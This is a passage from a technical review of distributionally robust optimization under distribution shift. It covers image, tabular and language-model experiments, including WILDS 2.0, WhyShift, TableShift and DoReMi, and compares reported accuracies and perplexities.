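| Hellinger and Hellinger | 57 | 220 |
| KL and Hellinger | 17 | 780 |

(The same α does not mean the same balance in each version, so the rows show the shapes of the rules and not a ranking.)

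If the true target distribution lies in both balls, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the target loss. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that the target lies in both. They give a lower bound on the first radius, because part of the distance between source and target can be measured from the inputs alone, but how much the relation between inputs and labels differs between the two remains unknown. The finite-sample bounds apply only to weights that do not depend on the loss, and only if the density ratio is bounded.

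Kepplinger and Vidyashankar tested the method on telling pullovers from coats in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The source is the 12,000 training pictures, and the target is the 2,000 test pictures with random noise added to every pixel. They compressed each picture to ten numbers, estimated the densities of these numbers, and predicted labels with a weighted average over nearby source pictures. For the weights that depend on the loss, they alternated between fitting the predictor and updating the weights, which solves the DRO problem only approximately.

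| Method | Accuracy on the noisy target |
|---|---|
| Source only, equal weights | 76.4% |
| KL and KL, with loss | 75.8% |
| KL and Hellinger, with loss | 77.8% |

The source-only predictor had reached 85.5% on the clean test pictures, so the best version recovers 1.4 of the 9.1 points lost to the noise. The weights that ignore the loss never improved on the source-only predictor, and as α approached 1, some of them produced a predictor that classified nearly every picture as a pullover. The fitting used no target labels, but Kepplinger and Vidyashankar say that they chose some settings knowing roughly how well these performed on the benchmark, so a gain of 1.4 points is weak evidence. The method is also poorly suited to this type of shift, because reweighting clean pictures does not produce noisy ones. KL DRO had the same limitation on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C.

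### A few labelled target examples

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Robust Generalization with Adaptive Optimal Transport Priors for Decision-Focused Learning*, use labelled target examples to decide where to place the ambiguity set. A ball around a single labelled picture of a truck represents trucks in general poorly, so they compare the picture with every class of a large source dataset using optimal transport, the matching problem that defines the Wasserstein distance. If the truck resembles source buses and tractors, the reference distribution for trucks becomes a mixture of the feature distributions of buses and tractors. They then use a Sinkhorn ball around this reference distribution to compute a score for each class.

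That score is a smoothed maximum over perturbed features for every class, including the correct one. A worst case for the loss would instead lower the correct class's score, so the training objective is related to DRO but is not strictly a worst-case loss.

In their main image experiment, Sun and Liu adapt a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which are different from those in CIFAR-100, using 1, 5 or 10 labelled pictures per class. They add Gaussian or Laplace noise to the features at test time. The baselines are plain fine-tuning, training on noisy copies of the labelled pictures, and Wasserstein DRO around the labelled pictures. The table gives accuracy at the lowest level of Laplace noise.

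| Labelled pictures per class | Fine-tuning | Noisy copies | Wasserstein DRO | Sun and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.5% |

Their method beat the best baseline in all 18 combinations of noise and number of labels, by 0.1 to 4.9 points, though the margin was less than one point in eight of them. Four more labels per class improved every method in the table except fine-tuning by about 30 points. Target labels also helped on Camelyon17, where one labelled slide from the new hospital improved ERM by 12 points.

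### Unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

These papers test on digits, small pictures and a few dozen birds. Other adaptation papers mostly use Office-31, Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet, whose domains are styles or collections of images. WILDS 2.0, the 2021 extension of WILDS by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, is much closer to the example of the hospital with unmarked slides. It added unlabelled data to every WILDS dataset except RxRx1 and Py150.

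The unlabelled examples come from the source domains, the validation domains, the target domains or further domains, depending on what a developer could realistically obtain. Camelyon17 gained about 600,000 tissue patches from each of its five hospitals, including the test hospital. iWildCam gained about 819,000 photographs from more than 3,000 other cameras. The molecule dataset gained 5 million molecules, and CivilComments gained about 1.5 million comments.

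The comparison covered three families of methods, none of them DRO. CORAL, DANN and a third method align source and target features. Pseudo-labelling, FixMatch and Noisy Student train on the model's predictions for the unlabelled data. SwAV (for images) and masked language modelling (for text) pretrain the network on unlabelled data. The researchers tuned the methods on labelled validation domains, as in the original WILDS, rather than on target labels.

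| Method | Camelyon17, average accuracy | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with data augmentation | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0 |

Unlabelled slides helped a great deal on Camelyon17, but only with the right method; DANN did far worse there than ERM. The best gain on the satellite images of FMoW was 3 points. No method beat ERM on iWildCam, and none beat it by more than the variation between runs on the text and molecule datasets. The ERM baseline here includes augmentation, which adds about 11 points on Camelyon17, where ERM without it scored 70.8%.

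With 100 target images per class, DANN and CORAL both beat source-only ERM on all three of Kim and colleagues' digit tasks. On WILDS 2.0, neither beats ERM on any dataset in the table. Success on digits is therefore a poor guide to success on field data, and the robust methods of 2026 have not yet been tested on field data. They would be a natural fit for a hospital with few slides, because their advantage on the digits was usually largest when target images were scarcest.

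### Whether the worst case is too cautious

A worst-case model seems to waste target data that already identify the shift. If an input's effect is 2 in one source and −1 in another, the maximin coefficient is zero, so the model does not use the input. A developer who knew that the target resembled the first source could explain much of the variance with a coefficient near 2.

*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) includes a version that changes the objective to minimizing the largest regret, which is the model's squared error minus that of the best model for the same target. With one coefficient, the regret is (β − b)², so the largest regret is minimized when the model's coefficient is halfway between the smallest and largest effects.

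| Source effects | Objective | Coefficient | Smallest explained variance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | Maximin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | Regret | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 and −1 | Maximin | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 and −1 | Regret | 0.5 | −1.25 | 2.25 |

The regret version no longer defaults to predicting zero when the sources disagree, but the last row shows that it can do worse than predicting zero. Which objective is better depends on whether a harmful prediction is worse than a missed one. With two sources of equal size, ordinary least squares on the pooled data also gives the midpoint, so the regret objective has an advantage over ERM only when the sources differ in size or there are more than two.

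Another reply is that caution should fade as target data accumulate, and a well-chosen ambiguity set lets it. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar illustrate this with a simpler problem, in which the developer has labels from both domains and wants to estimate the average label in the target. Let v_S and v_T be the sampling variances of the two sample averages, and let Δ be the largest plausible gap between the true ones. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error gives the target average the weight

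$$\alpha^*=\frac{v_S+\Delta^2}{v_T+v_S+\Delta^2}$$

and the source average the rest. With 1,000 source labels of variance 1 and a largest gap of 0.1, this weight is 10% for ten target labels and 92% for a thousand. If the gap could be as large as 1, it would be 91% even for ten. The worst case thus makes the developer rely on the source only while target labels are few and the domains are known to be close.

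Experiments also give some support for caution. When Kim and colleagues set both radii to zero, their method reduced to training on the averaged predictions of the source classifiers, and accuracy on the digits was noticeably lower than with moderate radii. With 100 target images per class, a wide range of radii worked well. With 10, accuracy changed sharply once the input radius reached 0.6, so the choice of radius matters more when the developer has less target data to base it on.

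These replies don't help a developer who has enough labelled target data to train on. The case for DRO is stronger when the developer has only unlabelled target data, because the developer can't tell from those data whether the relation between input and label has changed. But the protection then depends on the sources. If every available hospital differs from the new one in the same way, the worst case over their mixtures omits that difference, however many unlabelled slides the new hospital provides.

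## Tabular data from censuses, surveys and health records

Tables of records about people are a hard test for DRO because missing columns make Y|X-shift more likely than it is in photographs. WhyShift and TableShift, two benchmarks from 2023, use such tables to compare DRO with gradient-boosted trees, the usual choice for tabular data at the time. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are common implementations.

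### Places, years and institutions as domains

Liu and colleagues introduced the WhyShift benchmark in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Three of its five datasets come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS). Their tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two datasets cover taxi rides and US traffic accidents, and the tasks are to predict whether a ride lasts more than 30 minutes and whether an accident is severe. Each state, city or year is a domain. A model is trained on one domain, the source, and tested on the others, the targets.

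Liu and colleagues wanted new datasets because the older ones contained little Y|X-shift. They trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group in each of five common tabular benchmarks and tested it on the smallest. In the census dataset Adult, for example, these groups are white men and non-white women. The model's error on the smallest group was only slightly higher than that of a model trained on that group, so the relation between inputs and labels was largely the same in both groups.

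TableShift covers a wider range of subjects. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from the census, election and health surveys, hospital records, schools and lenders. They split each dataset by an attribute, such as the school or the type of health insurance, and kept some of that attribute's values out of the training data. The table shows the drop in accuracy on ten of the tasks for a tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model, whichever had the better validation accuracy.

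| Prediction | Attribute that separates training and test data | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| A borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| A person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| A college has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| An intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
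| A patient develops sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| A diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| A person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| A person voted for president | Region | 2.6 |
| A worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Like WILDS, TableShift includes only shifts that measurably hurt a well-tuned standard model. The size of the drop depends heavily on the split. In TableShift, a model predicting income loses 1.3 points in a new US region, whereas a similar model in WhyShift loses 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico.

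### Splitting a drop in accuracy

WhyShift uses the decomposition by Cai and colleagues from the first section. The density of the shared distribution S is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the input densities in the source and the target. Nobody has a sample from S, so the method reweights the two samples that exist:

1. Train a model on the source, and record its errors on held-out records from the source and the target.
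2. Pool the inputs from both places and train a second classifier to tell them apart. Let π(x) be its estimate of the probability that a record with input x comes from the target.
3. If the samples are equally large, weight each source record by π(x) and each target record by 1 − π(x). Both samples then have inputs distributed like S.
4. Compute the model's average error on the source, on the reweighted source, on the reweighted target, and on the target.
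5. Take the difference between each average and the next. The middle difference is the Y|X part, and the other two make up the X part.

When the source and target samples differ in size, the source weight becomes π/((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)), where α is the target's share of the pooled data. The target weight has the same denominator, with 1 − π as the numerator.

Suppose the only input is whether a worker has a degree. The source and target samples are equally large, and the model has these errors:

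| | Share of source | Share of target | Share of S | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| No degree | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

A degree holder in the pooled data has a 20% probability of coming from the target, so source workers with degrees get weight 0.2 and those without get weight 0.8. These weights make the two groups equally common. The four average errors are 12%, 15%, 25% and 28%, a total rise of 16 points. The rise from 15% to 25% is the Y|X part, which accounts for 10 points (about 63%). The first and last rises, of 3 points each, make up the X part.

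Namkoong's 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, explains that the two differences in the X part have different remedies. The first 3 points arise because S contains more of the workers that the model already found hard in the source, so importance weighting may help. The last 3 arise because the target has even more hard cases than S, so labelling more of these cases would help.

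The result also depends on the model, because the method measures how much the shift harms that model's predictions, not how much the data changed. WhyShift uses the best XGBoost configuration for each pair. If the relationship between input and label is different for people who appear only in the target, the method attributes the resulting harm to the X part, because S excludes those people.

### How often Y|X-shift dominates

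The 2023 version of WhyShift examines seven shifts closely. The first six are natural, and Liu and colleagues created the seventh by sampling Californians so that people aged 25 or younger made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. They trained 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each and fitted a straight line to source and target accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that this line accounts for.

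| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Y\|X part of the drop | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi rides | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
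| Public insurance | 2010 to 2017, New York State | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The line fits well for the two shifts in which X-shift dominates and poorly for the other five, so "accuracy on the line" is not a safe assumption under Y|X-shift. But the size of the Y|X part does not determine the fit. Among those five, the taxi data have the largest Y|X part but the best fit, and the accident data have the smallest Y|X part but the worst fit.

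Liu and colleagues also found that Y|X-shift usually dominates across 169 source-target pairs, but their 2023 figures are inconsistent. They give the share of such pairs as 80% in the introduction and 87.2% in the main analysis, which counts pairs where Y|X-shift accounts for more than half of the drop. They say accuracy drops by more than 8 points in all 169 pairs. However, 169 is also the total number of targets in the six natural settings (50 for each of three ACS tasks, 13 for accidents, and 3 each for taxis and years), and one of those pairs, the shift from 2010 to 2017, has a drop of only 6.4 points. The percentages may therefore describe all the pairs, not just those with large drops. The pairs are not independent, because all the targets in a setting share one source.

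Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across the 15 TableShift tasks and 19 kinds of model. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding about the line, but Gardner and colleagues pooled the tasks, which can raise the correlation because a task that is easy in the source is often easy in the target. Liu and colleagues looked within one source-target pair at a time, which is closer to what a developer does when choosing a model for a given task. TableShift also plots only tuned models, while WhyShift plots every configuration.

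The two benchmarks' findings conflict more seriously on the cause of the drops. In TableShift, source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explain about 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drops and their measure of Y|X-shift, and suggest, as an exploratory result, that X-shift may explain most of what remains. However, a label can become more common because the inputs changed or because its relation to them changed, so label frequencies cannot distinguish X-shift from Y|X-shift. WhyShift's method addresses the question more directly, though only for economic and traffic data.

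### DRO compared with tree ensembles

In the 2023 version of WhyShift, DRO had no consistent advantage. Liu and colleagues tested CVaR-DRO, χ²-DRO, outlier-resistant versions of both, and Group DRO, all with a plain neural network, and chose each method's configuration using validation data from the source. The DRO methods were competitive on moving house, taxi rides and the constructed age shift, but did worse on the other four. Their accuracy also varied greatly between configurations. Group DRO grouped the taxi and accident data by hour of day and the census data by sex, so its groups did not correspond to the shifts between places.

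Tree ensembles did well on the target in six of the seven settings, mainly because they were more accurate on the source to begin with. Their accuracy fell about as much from source to target as that of other methods. Methods that rebalance the data or enforce fairness, which Liu and colleagues ran on top of XGBoost, did about as well as XGBoost alone.

TableShift (2023) found similar results. Gardner and colleagues tuned each method with 100 trials and selected it by validation accuracy on the training domains. They trained a plain neural network with χ²-DRO, CVaR-DRO and Group DRO. They ran Group DRO, with domains as groups, only on the ten tasks that had several training domains. No method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on the target domain. The robust methods tended to lose less accuracy between source and target, but only because they were less accurate on the source.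 For example, a model that goes from 80% to 74% has a smaller drop than one that goes from 85% to 75%, but it is less accurate on both domains.

A second version of Group DRO used the two labels as groups and was meant to protect against changes in how common each label is. Methods of this kind often reduced accuracy in both the source and target domains. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt had already tested more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets and found that tree-based models do well on demographic subgroups, even compared with robust and fair learning methods.

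These comparisons change both the training objective and the type of model, since the DRO methods use neural networks and their strongest competitors are trees. Namkoong's 2024 talk reports an analysis of about 10,000 DRO models that separates the two effects. It relates accuracy to the type of model (tree, linear or neural network), the ambiguity set's distance and radius, the validation rule, and the share of Y|X-shift, while controlling for task and state. The type of model mattered most, and trees did best. The effect of the ambiguity set varied by task, and DRO was unreliable even when measured by accuracy in the worst state.

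The latest revision of the WhyShift paper (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from August 2025 and now titled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reaches the same conclusion with more data. It covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, up from 5 datasets, 22 methods and 86,000 configurations in the 2023 version. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way of choosing hyperparameters affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

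In the 2023 version, three selection rules that used only Californian data gave similar results for income in Puerto Rico, while validation on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both DRO and trees. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) identifies how developers split data between training and validation as a key reason why neural networks for tables do poorly on later data.

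### Why a ball around the source can miss the target

Under Y|X-shift, an ambiguity set may have to be so large to include the target distribution that it makes the model too conservative.

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain education, age and occupation have a high income in the source, but only 20% do in the target. If these people are the whole population and a model is trained with CVaR and cross-entropy loss, CVaR's cap of 1/α on the weights limits how far the opponent can shift the income distribution.

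| α | Share of high incomes that the set allows | DRO's predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ERM) | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 56% to 67% | 56% |
| 80% | 50% to 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% to 100% | 50% |

Only the last set contains the target, but that set also contains a population in which everyone has a high income, so the safest prediction is 50%. The best prediction for the target is 20%, but DRO cannot reach it at any α, because the source data does not indicate whether the share of people with high incomes will fall or rise. A KL or χ² ball has the same problem, since it also allows changes in both directions.

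If nobody with this profile has a low income in the source data, no ball of this kind contains the target. A Wasserstein ball can contain it, by moving a similar person's record or changing a label, but its radius does not indicate the direction of the real change either.

Namkoong reports the same mismatch on census data in a talk. The worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained on California did not resemble any real target state. On the public insurance task, training LightGBM and XGBoost on the worst-case distribution from KL DRO improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced overall accuracy in the target states.

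A more specific ambiguity set does not automatically solve the problem. In the public insurance data from Nebraska and Louisiana, the largest Y|X-shift involves income. When the worst-case shift was restricted to a few columns and the label, results varied a lot with the choice of columns. Namkoong concludes that developers should base ambiguity sets on observed shifts instead of choosing them for mathematical convenience, but this requires data on earlier shifts or from the target.

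### Supplying the missing information

Liu and colleagues used target data to find where the relation between inputs and income differed between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted a model for each place on the shared distribution, then used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college graduates working in fields such as management, business and education, which often depend on communication. Because Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, they suspected that the models disagreed because the data had no column for language.

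Adding each person's English proficiency from the census survey reduced the drop in XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so it helped with one target but did not make the features more robust in general. Labels from Puerto Rico also helped. Adding 250 records from the group with the largest disagreement improved five standard models more than adding 250 random records did.

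A developer may not know which column is missing. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried using a language model to supply background knowledge. They turned each row into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and added a description of the task. The encoder e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct converted this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, from which a small neural network made predictions. In some versions, the network also received an embedding of information about the state, such as Wikipedia's text on its economy.

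The experiment used three ACS tasks and every ordered pair of 51 domains (the states and one other area), for a total of 3 × 51 × 50 = 7,650 pairs. It compared 22 algorithms, including XGBoost, LightGBM and five DRO methods (KL, χ², Wasserstein, CVaR and Unified DRO), with 261,000 configurations in all. The table counts the pairs where the best method led the second best by more than one point and shows how often the embedding method was the best.

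| Task | Embeddings, no fine-tuning | Embeddings, fine-tuned on 32 target records |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Both columns use target labels, because even the first version used 32 labelled target records to choose hyperparameters. The measure also leaves out all pairs with a close result and doesn't reflect the size of the wins. On public insurance, the average gain from fine-tuning was 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs, but 5.4 points across the 500 worst. Zeng and colleagues did not train trees on the embeddings, because trees are slow with so many inputs. The comparison therefore changes both the inputs and the type of model.

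With 64 labelled target records, using half for fine-tuning and half for validation did better on two of the three tasks than using all of them for validation. A DRO developer who has even a few dozen target labels should therefore compare a robust method with fine-tuning.

### Tabular foundation models

By 2026, developers could also use tabular foundation models, large networks pretrained on many tables. These networks take the labelled training table as part of their input and predict a new row's label without further training. The best-known series, TabPFN, was pretrained on artificial tables. It has good average accuracy but can do poorly on rare groups. In one simulation with four groups, the two larger groups made up 90% of the training table. TabPFN's accuracy was about 66% averaged over the four groups and about 31% on the worst one.

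*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) adapts tabular foundation models with DRO. The last stage of one such model, TabPFN-3, gives each labelled row an attention weight, and the predicted probability of a label is the total weight of the rows with that label. Kim and colleagues retrain only the small network that scales the numbers from which TabPFN-3 computes these weights. This network has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model.

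One version uses Group DRO without group labels by clustering the training rows by their TabPFN embeddings, separately for each class label, and treating each cluster as a group. The other uses the multi-source ambiguity set from the section on domain adaptation, with subsets of the training table as the sources. In the simulation, the Group DRO version raised the median attention weight that rows from rare groups placed on their own group from 0.23 to 0.56.

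The main comparison covers five tabular datasets, including Adult, bank marketing, credit-card defaults, and the ACS income task in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The researchers combined attributes with labels to define the test groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged within each column. GEORGE, an earlier method, also runs Group DRO on estimated groups but trains its own network from scratch.

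| Method | Five tables | Income, same state | Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 46.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 47.9% | 66.8% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| GEORGE | 62.9% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN-3, Group DRO | 72.6% | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| TabPFN-3, multi-source DRO | 69.3% | 71.2% | 71.9% |

The training objective clearly matters here. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same 8,320 parameters with ERM, worst-group accuracy on the five tables was 47.3%, compared with 72.6% for Group DRO. Four other foundation models gained between 15 and 22 points on these tables. The ambiguity set made little difference in WhyShift, but accuracy there was usually measured on a whole target population rather than on the worst group.

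Part of the gain may come from balancing the labels. Each estimated group contains only one label, so Group DRO can also increase the weight of a rare label, and class balancing had explained much of JTT's success on the image datasets. XGBoost with balanced classes would be a fairer baseline than standard XGBoost. DRO lowered worst-group accuracy in Massachusetts, from 77.0% to 70.9% with Group DRO and to 72.8% with the multi-source version.

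The transfers between states are much easier than the transfer from California to Puerto Rico. The last two columns of the table cover the same three target states, and XGBoost's accuracy averaged over groups is only 0.9 points lower when it trains on another state (78.2% instead of 79.1%). Kim and colleagues designed their method for subpopulation shift, so its success here does not show that DRO can handle a large Y|X-shift.

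## DRO in the training of language models

The text used to train language models rarely comes with group labels like those in Waterbirds, so a developer who wants to use DRO has to decide what counts as a group. The choice depends on the stage of training.

| Stage | Possible groups | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on large text collections | Topics, or sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub | Perplexity on new text from the same sources, and accuracy on separate tasks |
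| Preference training | People with different preferences | Agreement with each group, or with another collection of preferences |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, or prompts of similar difficulty | Share of problems solved on each task |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 32 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens.

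Shift benchmarks such as WILDS fix the training and test data and vary only the method. In pretraining, the method often sets the training mixture, and most of the test text comes from sources in that mixture. Lower average perplexity then shows that the model learned those sources better. To show robustness, an evaluation has to measure performance on the source where the model does worst or on a new kind of text.

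### Topics as groups

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained small language models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews and added varying amounts of news. Perplexity on new reviews was 32 after training on reviews alone. It rose to 43 with nine news sentences for every review sentence, although the number of reviews had not changed.

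Their method, topic CVaR, sorts the sentences into ten topics by automatic clustering and lets the opponent reweight whole topics. It lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase that the news data had caused. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, its perplexity was about 4 points lower than that of ordinary training. The TripAdvisor result is better evidence of robustness, because hotel reviews are not a subpopulation of the training data, which consisted of restaurant reviews and news. However, Oren and colleagues chose the training settings for both methods by tuning an ordinary model on Yelp, so they knew roughly what the test data would look like.

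Two changes to standard CVaR made this work. First, the opponent reweights whole topics instead of single sentences. When it could reweight single sentences, perplexity exceeded 80, because it put weight on garbled sentences that resemble no real test data. Second, training uses the excess of the model's loss over the best possible loss. Suppose the model's loss is 4.2 on news and 3.6 on reviews, but the best possible model would reach 4.1 and 2.9. Raw loss would prioritize news, where the loss can fall by only 0.1, while excess loss prioritizes reviews, where it can fall by 0.7. Oren and colleagues estimated the best possible loss for each topic with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. The method still works if these estimates are too high, provided they are all too high by the same amount.

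Excess loss thus addresses Group DRO's trouble with noisy groups, and it is close to the regret objective from domain adaptation.

### How DoReMi sets the training mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used Group DRO to choose data for a larger model instead of to train that model. Their main experiment used The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, and had four steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on The Pile's default mixture.
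2. Train a proxy model of the same size with Group DRO, treating each source as a group. For every token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's, and count negative differences as zero. The average difference in each source is its excess loss, and sources with a high excess loss gain weight.
3. Average the weights over all 200,000 training steps, and discard the proxy.
4. Draw a new training set with these average weights, and train a model with 8 billion parameters on it in the ordinary way.

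The first two steps took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. The method uses the reference model's loss as an estimate of the best possible loss, but that model was trained only on the default mixture. The excess loss therefore measures how much worse the proxy does on each source than a model trained on the default mixture.

The large model averaged 26.6% accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity also fell on all 22 sources, including those that received less weight.

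DoReMi can improve performance across sources despite the usual trade-off in DRO, because changing the mixture also changes how much the model can learn from a fixed amount of text. Xie and colleagues give an example with three sources. One always repeats the same token, one draws its tokens at random with equal probability, and one lies in between. The model starts by assuming equal probabilities, so it needs no data from the random source, and it learns the repetitive one quickly. DoReMi gave the three sources 39%, 0% and 61% of the training data, and the model improved on both sources it could learn from.

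Using the excess loss was essential to DoReMi's improvement on the worst source. With models of 280 million parameters, that source's log-perplexity (the average loss per token) was 2.39 under the default mixture and 2.19 under DoReMi. When Xie and colleagues used the proxy's raw loss instead, the worst log-perplexity was 2.66, so targeting the hardest sources directly gave a worse result than the default mixture.

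The DRO-trained proxies themselves did poorly. The table gives log-perplexity on the worst source, and all the models in a row are the same size.

| Parameters | Default mixture | Proxy trained with Group DRO | New model trained on DoReMi's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

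At the three larger sizes, the proxy model was worse than the default model on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that scaling the loss on a source works less well than drawing more examples from it. DoReMi's success is therefore evidence for using the mixture that Group DRO finds, but not for using Group DRO to train a robust language model.

The weights also depend on the size of the proxy. With a 280-million-parameter proxy, 61% of the data came from Pile-CC, a collection of web pages. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, Pile-CC's share was 12%, and the largest share, 33%, came from OpenWebText2, another web collection. All the resulting mixtures helped the 8-billion-parameter model, but by very different amounts.

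| Parameters of the proxy | Average accuracy on five tasks | Log-perplexity on the worst source |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy (default mixture) | 20.0% | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 21.1% | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 22.5% | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 26.6% | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 22.4% | 1.58 |

The well-known gain of 6.5 points came from one proxy size, while the other three sizes produced gains of between 1 and 2.5 points. Xie and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so part of the difference may be chance. The default model's log-perplexities are also oddly similar, between 1.58 and 1.71 for sources as different as program code and film subtitles.

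The size of the gain also depends on the data. On GLaM, a dataset with 8 sources, the weights from the first round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. The second round used the first round's weights to train its reference model, and the resulting weights matched the accuracy of weights tuned on the test tasks.

### Tests by other teams

In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained 1-billion-parameter models on The Pile. With DoReMi's published weights, average test perplexity was 0.7% worse than with the default mixture, but Xie's team had computed those weights with a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). With weights recomputed for the right tokenizer, perplexity was 2.6% better than with the default. The recomputed weights were also the worst of the methods compared on only 2 of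 the 22 sources, while the default was the worst on 7, which is the kind of evenness one would expect from a worst-case objective.

Albalak and colleagues' own method did even better on average. It adjusts the mixture during training and favours sources with a high raw loss, although favouring such sources had failed in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Its weights ended up closer to equal than the default weights, so it may have avoided the extreme mixtures that raw loss can produce.

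Equal weights are a hard baseline to beat. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods with stratified sampling, which draws the same amount from every source and needs no extra training runs. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, another large text collection. The table shows average test perplexity with stratified sampling and the change under two other methods. Their own method, also called Aioli, measures during training how text from each source affects the loss on all the others.

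| Sources | Stratified sampling | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi improved on stratified sampling in three settings, by less than half a point each time, and did much worse in two. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to DoReMi's update, which implicitly assumes that training on text from one source lowers the loss only on that source. But a model also learns much of what it needs for Wikipedia from web pages. None of the other four methods they tested beat stratified sampling in every setting, including a search that used ten full training runs.

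This comparison measures average perplexity, whereas DoReMi is designed to reduce the worst excess loss. It is good evidence that DoReMi does not reliably improve the average, but it does not show how well the models did on the worst source.

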